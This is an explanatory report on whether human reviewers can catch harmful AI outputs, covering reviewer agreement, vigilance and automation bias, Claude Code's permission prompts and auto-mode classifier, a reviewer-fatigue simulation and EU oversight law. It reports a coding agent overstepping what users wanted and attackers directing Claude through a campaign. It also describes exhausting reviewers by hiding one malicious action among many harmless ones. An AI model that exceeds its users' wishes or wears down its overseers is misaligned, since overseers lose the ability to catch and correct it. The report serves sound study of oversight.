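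The delay can continue even after a reviewer makes a quick decision. The alerts in the institute's tests didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent who opened one in the evening could not tell whether it concerned that morning or the last ten minutes. Many parents will never get an alert because, as Common Sense Media pointed out in 2025, the alerts work only if parents know about them, link the accounts and have their teenager's consent.

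### Holding the answer until someone has read it

If the system holds an answer until a reviewer has checked it, the user can't read it before the review, however long the queue is. The drawback is that other users in the queue have to wait for their answers too.

Holding every answer for review would make an ordinary chatbot intolerably slow. If each reply took a minute to check, a user who exchanged ten messages with the model would wait at least ten minutes in total, even with the thousands of readers that the example service would need. The delay could harm some users, such as a frightened teenager who asks for help at night. Facebook considered a delay on live video after Christchurch and rejected it. It argued that, with millions of broadcasts a day, a delay would not solve the problem and would slow down the user reports that bring in reviewers and emergency services.

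The operator could hold only the answers that its classifier flags. In the example service, with reviewers around the clock, the average wait would be a few minutes. Nearly all the users who waited would have done nothing wrong, but they are only 0.4% of the total, which many operators could probably accept. The operator would not hold any answers in the ten harmful conversations that the classifier misses.

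The operator also has to decide what to do with a held answer when the queue gets too long. If the service releases it after, say, ten minutes, an attacker can wait, or flood the queue with suspicious requests. If the service discards it, the classifier has in effect blocked the answer without human review, and nearly all the answers it blocks are harmless. Discarding is easy to defend when a request might concern a biological weapon, but much harder when a novelist wants help with a murder scene.

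Approval works far better where people already expect to wait, as when a doctor signs a prescription before the pharmacy fills it. It also suits AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, because an operator can often tell in advance which actions can't be undone. An agent can read files and draft emails freely, then stop for approval before it deletes the files or sends the emails. The attackers in Anthropic's case worked in much the same way, letting Claude run by itself for most of the campaign and stepping in at perhaps four to six points, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to a break-in.

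An agent's software can recognise a payment or a deletion by the type of command, but in a chat, a dangerous recipe and a harmless one are both just text. An operator that wants to hold only the dangerous answers for review needs an automated check that can tell them apart within seconds, before a reviewer has seen either.

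## How well do reviewers recognise a harmful output when they see it?

A reviewer who receives the right conversation in time must still recognise the harm. The 80% recognition rate in the example service is an assumption. Developers rarely publish how often their reviewers are right, so the best evidence comes from research in which people label model outputs as harmful or harmless, or try to find mistakes in them. The participants usually knew what they were looking for and had not spent a full day moderating, so a reviewer near the end of a shift would probably do worse.

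### How often two people agree

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people read 1,050 prompts, each with a model's response, and decide whether the response went along with a malicious request. The two gave the same answer 92.6% of the time. That sounds high, but most of the responses were harmless, and two people who seldom call anything harmful will usually agree even if they choose at random. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

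κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Annotator A marked 161 responses as harmful and annotator B marked 103. If both had picked that many at random, they would have agreed 77.9% of the time. They actually agreed 92.6% of the time, so κ is (0.926 − 0.779) ÷ (1 − 0.779), or about 0.66.

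Researchers commonly call a κ of that size substantial. The counts are less impressive. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | B marked harmful | B marked harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A marked harmful | 93 | 68 |
| A marked harmless | 10 | 879 |

At least one annotator judged 171 responses harmful, but both did so for only 93 of them. If A was always right, B had a recall of 58% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%. If B was always right, A had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 7.2%. The assumed recall of 80% falls between 58% and 90%, so it is only a reasonable guess. Both annotators may also have missed some of the same harmful responses, which agreement statistics cannot detect.

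Agreement between reviewers depends heavily on the material and on who reads it. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety test, two annotators judged 500 prompts with an agreement score (κ) of 0.82. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of models' written reasoning, tested 12 candidate annotators and kept the eight who scored above 60%. Those eight worked in two groups, which reached 0.74 and 0.80 on a version of κ for more than two people. A third of the candidates had failed a test with a fairly low pass mark, so an operator that hires reviewers quickly and without testing should expect lower agreement.

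The lowest of these figures is the most relevant to an operator that wants people to catch what software misses. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators reached a κ of only 0.55 on prompts chosen from those that a strong safety classifier had labelled wrongly. A classifier trained on their pooled labels still did slightly better than one trained on the original labels. But when a single reviewer judges one of these cases, the next reviewer would often reverse the decision.

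### Mistakes, vague rules and different values

Two reviewers can disagree without either being careless. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate the causes of disagreement because each needs a different remedy. Some disagreement comes from errors, such as judging the user's question instead of the model's answer, which training and spot checks can reduce. Some comes from vague rules. A ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur, but a better-written rule would. Reviewers also disagree because they hold different values, and then somebody has to decide whose view the service will follow.

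The causes overlap, since making a rule clearer often means choosing between values. But a company can make that choice and tell its reviewers to apply the rule even if they disagree with it. Its reviewers may therefore agree with each other more often than research annotators who had only a short instruction, at least on cases the rule's writers foresaw.

Experts do not reliably agree when they rate model outputs. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists used the same instructions to score eight aspects of safety and quality. The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters give the same response similar scores and near 0 when the score depends mostly on who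 gives it. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention-deficit disorder. In some comparisons, one rater's scores differed from another's by an average of 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that these gaps came from coherent but incompatible approaches rather than mistakes. The approaches variously prioritised safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural background.

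If psychiatrists like these decided which conversations justified alerting a parent, the decision could depend on who was on shift. But there were only three raters, and scoring eight qualities on a scale is harder than deciding whether someone needs urgent help. Psychiatrists would presumably agree more often about an obvious emergency.

### Harm that a reader cannot see

Ordinary readers would not recognise some harmful outputs as harmful. Most adults can spot a threat, but few can tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. A reviewer without the relevant training has to guess or send every technical answer to a specialist. Reviewers who guess will approve some dangerous protocols and reject some useless ones, because the two may look equally scientific.

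Language is a simpler barrier, since reviewers cannot judge a text they cannot read, but even fluent reviewers have difficulty. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety test in 13 language settings, recruited people whose first or main language matched the text, showed them the relevant safety rule and asked whether the text broke it. Individual answers matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% for model responses, which the researchers had deliberately placed close to the limits of the rules. A model had produced the labels, so some mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

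Other outputs look harmless until the reader sees the rest of the conversation. A paragraph about how a medicine affects the heart could come from a pharmacology lesson, and only an earlier message would show that the user wants to hurt someone. A reviewer who saw only the prompts would make the opposite mistake and report far too many harmful outputs. In Mishra and colleagues' full collection, 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful, because the models usually refused or gave a safe answer.

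Even after reading the whole conversation, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a reply is harmful. Jafari and colleagues point out that the same reply can help one user and harm another, depending on facts that the rater cannot observe. A clinician would know the patient's history and could watch their face. Reading the user's earlier chats would help a reviewer, but it could lengthen a one-minute review to fifteen minutes.

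### Twenty thousand marks a day

Suppose that the example service hired the 2,778 reviewers it needs to read all its traffic. They recognise 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly mark 2% of harmless ones. Each day they would mark

100 × 0.80 = 80 harmful conversations

999,900 × 0.02 = 19,998 harmless conversations

Only one in 250 marked conversations would be harmful. If an operator banned the account behind every marked conversation, almost everyone it banned would be innocent, even though its reviewers correctly judged 98% of the conversations they read.

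The result does not depend much on the assumed error rates. Reviewers who performed like either of Mishra and colleagues' annotators would have the same problem:

| Reviewers | Recall | False-positive rate | Conversations marked per day | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 80% | 2% | about 20,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Like annotator A | 90% | 7.2% | about 72,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Like annotator B | 58% | 1.1% | about 11,000 | about 1 in 200 |

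These false-positive rates probably overestimate how often reviewers would wrongly mark ordinary traffic. About half the prompts in the study were malicious, while most real users want help with things like homework or dinner, which no sensible reviewer would mark as harmful. But for even half of the marks to be right at 80% recall, reviewers could wrongly mark only one harmless conversation in 12,500. A reviewer reading 360 conversations a day could make one such mistake every seven weeks.

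The operator could have a second person check every conversation the first reader marks. If the second readers had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, both readers would mark 64 harmful conversations and about 400 harmless ones, so about one in seven of the conversations marked twice would be harmful. The service would need 56 more people, and the second readers would wrongly clear 16 harmful conversations. The improvement would be smaller in practice because mistakes are rarely independent. For example, a realistic murder scene that alarms one reader is likely to alarm the next.

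A classifier improves the reviewers' precision with far less extra work, because the existing 14 reviewers can read everything it flags. Of the 4,090 conversations it flags, 90 are harmful. Reviewers with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would mark 72 of the harmful conversations and 80 of the harmless ones, so nearly half their marks would be right. The harmless conversations it flags look suspicious, so reviewers would probably make more mistakes on them. At a 7% false-positive rate, about one mark in five would be right, which is still 50 times better than one in 250.

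### Finding mistakes in work that looks right

Studies of harm labels rarely have known correct answers, unlike experiments on whether people notice faulty code, where the researchers know where the faults are. Recognising a bug isn't the same as recognising a jailbreak's output, but both require someone to be suspicious of fluent, finished work.

In one such experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. The study produced 71 usable cases of a hidden mistake:

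| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the mistake, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the mistake but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the mistake | 28 |

Participants fixed 39% of the hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 cases where the mistake remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager could not have found the bad reviews by asking people how sure they were. Looking for people who did no extra checking would not have helped either, because participants did some in 65 of the 71 cases.

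Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though fixing a mistake itself takes time. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The most hopeful result is that the share of hidden mistakes participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after the first three tasks, when they saw how their solutions had done. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that an operator could improve its reviewers' performance by showing them what they missed. However, the operator would first have to find the missed cases.

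The 39% figure is also specific to these tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the mistakes in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, and at least one participant said the work felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. Professional reviewers with clear rules might do much better.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which tested whether persuasive explanations mislead people. Each of 86 Python programmers judged ten model-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what a program's result should look like. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers accepted 74% of the right assertions (a false-positive rate of 26%) but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones (their recall). They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, at roughly 4 out of 5.

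Some assertions came with a plain-English comment, but overall the comments did not make the programmers more accurate. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and they raised average confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment. A chatbot's answer usually comes with a fluent explanation, so a reviewer who relies on that explanation may be misled in the same way. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and newer models may make errors that are fewer but harder to notice.

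### People and a model judge on the same responses

Mishra and colleagues also gave their 1,050 prompts and responses to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter Google model. It agreed with annotator A on 95.4% of them (κ = 0.83) and with annotator B on 92.6% (κ = 0.67). The model agreed with A more closely than B did, and with B about as closely as A did. The published totals imply that, of the 103 responses B marked as harmful, the model also marked 94 and A marked 93.

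By this measure, the operator would not improve accuracy by replacing the model with a second person like A or B. The comparison can't establish that the model was right, because the researchers had no better standard than the human labels, and a model may make the same mistakes as people. But the researchers could then use the model to label about 42,000 responses, which would have taken one person 117 working days at 360 a day.

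### False citations in court filings

Courts provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Lawyers have a professional duty to check the documents they file, and they can look up every case they cite. In *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), two lawyers filed a document citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and supplied what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

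That case is listed in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). People don't always check properly even after being caught. In June 2026 Masnick reported on the website Techdirt that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had filed a corrected version of a brief that contained false citations, and that the corrected version contained more of them.

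The database cannot show how often human checking fails. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database therefore omits false citations that lawyers delete before filing and those that nobody notices. Many entries also concern people who represented themselves, so perhaps no trained person checked those filings. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, "all things considered". The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful.

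A larger study, *A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026), examined citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% were defective each year, both before and after chatbots became available. So lawyers were already letting many bad citations through when people wrote them all. The steady rate may mean that invented cases are rare, but Sobel and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell invented cases from human errors at this scale. An increase of a fraction of a percentage point would be hard to detect against the existing 6%.

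In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found that references to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 such references. Journals' own processes and moderators at preprint sites, which host papers before formal review, caught only a fraction of them.

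An invented citation is one of the easiest model errors to confirm, since a search for the source will find nothing. The people who let these through mostly lacked a reason to search rather than the expertise to catch the error, because a false citation looks like a real one. A chat reviewer with 60 seconds per conversation would have the same trouble with an invented fact or a wrong dose, and much less time to look it up.

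Software can search for every citation, whether or not it looks suspicious. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test by inserting errors into 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs. According to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web caught all the citations to non-existent cases and 82.8% of the errors overall, but did less well on subtler faults such as misquotation. The model also found more than ten typing errors that lawyers had made and overlooked in citations written before language models were available to them.

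## What do fatigue and repetition do to reviewers?

The programmers in those experiments judged six or ten items each, but a reviewer in the example service reads 360 conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, though mostly with radar screens, X-rays and cockpit instruments rather than text.

### Attention over a long watch

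In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why trained radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job, in which observers watched a hand move around a blank clock face in regular steps for up to two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. In the results he published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In later experiments with other tasks, at least half of the decline usually happened in the first 15 minutes.

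Psychologists call the decline in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its cause. Observers may become less able to tell a target from other events, they may see the difference as well as before but want more certainty before reporting it, or they may stop paying attention for a while. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when two teams used the same statistical method and reached opposite conclusions about the first two explanations. Recent studies more consistently support growing caution and lapses of attention, according to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. That is fairly good news for an operator, because feedback can correct a reviewer's caution and breaks can reduce lapses.

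The clock test exaggerates the problem for chat review in some ways. A double jump lasts only a moment, while a conversation stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Reading is also more varied than watching a clock. In several experiments with complex displays, people's performance declined little or not at all over hours of watching, although they missed many signals throughout. But performance falls faster when items arrive quickly, so a reviewer with ten seconds per message is probably closer to Mackworth's observers than one with three minutes.

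### When harm is rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a shift. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, they gave up each search sooner.

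Some of these misses may have happened because people who had pressed "no" a hundred times pressed it again before they noticed the target. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then ran harder searches that looked more like real baggage X-rays, and volunteers still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button is easy to add and worth having, but it probably won't fix the misses in difficult cases.

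The effect also appears with text. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to process in a mock office job, with attacks hidden in 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were more likely to succeed when only 1% of the emails contained one.

In the example service, harmful conversations make up 2.2% of the classifier's queue, between Wolfe's two lowest rates. If reviewers missed rare harm as often as his volunteers missed rare tools, they would catch between 63 and 76 of the 90 harmful conversations in the queue. The assumed recall of 80% gives 72, so it already allows for about this many misses.

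Without the classifier, reviewers would read a random sample in which only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, so each reviewer would come across one about every 28 working days. Nobody in these experiments searched for anything that rare. Recall would presumably be lower than 80%, which would make the earlier estimates for random sampling too optimistic.

### Deferring to the software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), with students flying a simulated aircraft. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions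 when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

Experience reduces reviewers' tendency to follow wrong suggestions but doesn't remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%.

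People can also trust software too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that nobody understands well how this interacts with automation bias. I expect the software's track record largely determines which tendency is stronger in a review queue.

A reviewer in the example service who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 97.8% of the time. Reviewers who see so many false alarms will probably learn to distrust flags. They may still defer to the software about conversations it has not flagged, because they seldom see the ones it should have flagged.

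### What the material does to the people who read it

The evidence on psychological harm comes from surveys, diagnoses and lawsuits, because it would be unethical to run an experiment that exposed people to years of abuse material. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to reports in December 2024. These moderators were suing the company and weren't compared with another group, so the diagnoses can't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed a wider group and found that moderators with more frequent exposure to distressing material reported more distress, though people who were already distressed may also remember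 more of what they saw.

Text can harm reviewers too. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had labelled passages about child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for OpenAI, through a contractor called Sama. All four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Three said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama said the number was 70. Even 250 is well below the 360 a day expected of a reviewer at the example service, although a far higher share of what the Kenyan workers read was disturbing.

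OpenAI wanted those labels to train software that detects toxic text. An operator that chooses a classifier over human review may therefore still need people to read such text, but they read a training set once instead of every day's traffic.

A better classifier also raises the share of harmful conversations in the reviewers' queue. Each of the 14 reviewers would see about six harmful conversations a day with the classifier, compared with about one every five or six weeks without it. Google researchers found in 2019 that showing moderators images in greyscale reduced their emotional effect, but there is no equally simple way to soften a written description that a reviewer has to understand.

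### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its original default mode, it asked the user to approve commands and file changes before carrying them out, so the user was doing review before release, sometimes hundreds of times a day. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

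That rate alone is poor evidence of inattention. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user who rejected only those would approve 99.9%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read some requests closely. But people may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so these rejections are weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

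Anthropic therefore tested this directly. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

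| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. That is lower than their overall rate, so the commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people too. Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

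Repetition appears to have made the testers worse at catching dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who clicked through more prompts may already have been less careful. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. They probably weren't expecting danger, much like Wolfe's volunteers after a run of empty pictures.

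The 13.6% may underestimate how carefully people protect their own work, since the testers used a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run longer without interruption. Still, its figures on users' settings also show that many users had chosen to stop reviewing. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through automatically.

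Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In auto mode, a classifier checks the riskier actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

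In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, though few of the testers were nearly that careful. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If each extra request makes a reviewer less careful, an operator could reduce safety by asking for more reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this problem for a coding agent. In the simulation, software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones that use up attention.

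The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity (C) of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and remains at 20% after that.

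Turan applied the formula to 125 proposed actions, of which 83 counted as dangerous because they either needed approval or should have been blocked. The simulation gave these results:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when a person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
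| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. Sending the other 45 as well raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 42% to 57%.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that sent 26%, it never succeeded until there had been about 100 harmless actions. A patient attacker could eventually tire the reviewer enough to succeed under either policy.

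These figures do not measure human fatigue, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no human reviewers. He also labelled all 125 actions himself. Where the paper compares several reviewers' opinions, those reviewers are language models playing different roles. Turan states these limits and presents the result as a reason to run a study with people.

Anthropic's testers also started at about 17%, compared with 100% in the formula, and fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, where the formula with a capacity of 25 gives 50%. The formula leaves out recovery after a break. For someone reading 360 conversations in a day, it predicts an average recall of about 30%, but nobody has tested this. The simulation shows that more review can be worse under plausible conditions, but an operator would have to measure its own reviewers to find the point at which that happens.

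### Which remedies work

Rest is the remedy with the oldest evidence. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, feedback on performance, or a telephone call during the watch could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay special attention made no difference. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

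Long breaks use up a lot of reading time. If the example service's 14 reviewers alternated half an hour of reading with half an hour off through an eight-hour shift, they would read 3,360 conversations a day, too few to clear the 4,090 flags. EU aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. On that schedule, the reviewers could read 4,480 a day, enough to clear all the flags.

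With rotation, a reviewer could spend the ten minutes away from the queue writing up a referral or answering an appeal. Rotating between subjects can also limit how much abuse material one person reads, but it spreads the exposure over more people, and a reviewer who often changes subjects may know less about each.

Planted test items keep targets from becoming too rare and give reviewers feedback that ordinary work almost never provides. Airports, for example, project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tell screeners whether they noticed them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports supporting laboratory evidence that people who train with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become rare.

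An operator could plant four harmful conversations among the 360 each reviewer reads a day, which would take up about 1% of their reading time. After 20 working days, each reviewer would have judged 80 planted conversations, enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about nine percentage points. But planted conversations only test for tricks the operator already knows, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. They also add to the disturbing material reviewers read.

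A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 70% of the harm, together they catch 91%. Reading the whole queue twice would take 23 reviewers instead of 14. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see the first one's decision, or if both rely on the same software. Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

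Sending reviewers fewer and better flags reduces their workload and makes harmful cases less rare among the flags they see. If the example service's classifier could halve its false alarms without missing more harm, each reviewer would have about 150 flags a day and more than two minutes for each. In practice, fewer false alarms often mean more misses. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions. Adding a second, more careful stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

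Breaks and planted items are probably the best place to start, because they are cheap and an operator can measure whether they work. But neither gives a team enough time to read everything, and several AI agents working at once can produce more requests than any team can review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of such systems.

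### Laws that require human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education, credit scoring and public services. *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias. For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

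Most ordinary chatbot conversations fall outside these high-risk categories, so Article 14 does not generally require operators to have people read them. Article 14 is relevant here because lawmakers, like operators who rely on reviewers, assumed that a person can catch the software's mistakes.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. People are mostly unable to do the oversight that the policies require. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a human overseer gives false reassurance and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. In comments on Google's automated bans of Gmail accounts, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm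 oversight* (2025), Green said that human overseers have many cases to review and "are on a tight schedule".

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that justification. An operator of a chat service could apply the same test by planting harmful conversations and publishing how many its reviewers caught.

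One reply is that Article 14 already accounts for human weakness. It requires effective oversight and warns about automation bias, and another article requires the organisation using the system to choose competent, trained overseers and support them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read "effectively" as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, so a warning label would not be enough. Training can help somewhat. In Skitka and colleagues' 2000 experiment, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still missed just as many events that the automated aid did not flag.

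That mixed result suggests that awareness is a weak remedy for reviewers who rely on software to tell them where to look. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the article places the duty of awareness on the company that provides the system, even though workload, tiredness and training depend largely on the organisation that uses it. Proving a violation would also be difficult, since one wrong decision can't establish a bias. Experts might have to look for signs in the records, such as approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the case.

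A rule that pushes overseers to resist the software can also backfire by leading them to reject correct outputs. The lawmakers may have accepted that risk to keep people in charge. Green's critics can fairly add that the public needs people to hear appeals, but a person can do that without catching every error beforehand.

Article 14 does not yet apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late, and most are still unwritten. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research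 on how people work with AI.

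## What happened when services relied on people to catch or act on harmful use?

Operators rarely publish details when they ban a user or alert the police in time, and they usually have privacy reasons not to. Even a published count of police referrals, like OpenAI's, therefore reveals little about how many attacks reviewers prevented. The best-known cases are mostly failures, so they can show how human review breaks down but not how often it does. Much of the detail about them comes from anonymous employees or from lawyers who are suing the company.

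### How Grok came to undress people in public

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI also owned in January 2026. A user can reply to somebody's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person used to need a special tool, a source picture, a private place to make the image and a separate site to post it on. On X, all of this became one public step, with no gap between making an image and publishing it.

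In December 2025, xAI let everyone with an X account edit pictures with Grok. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

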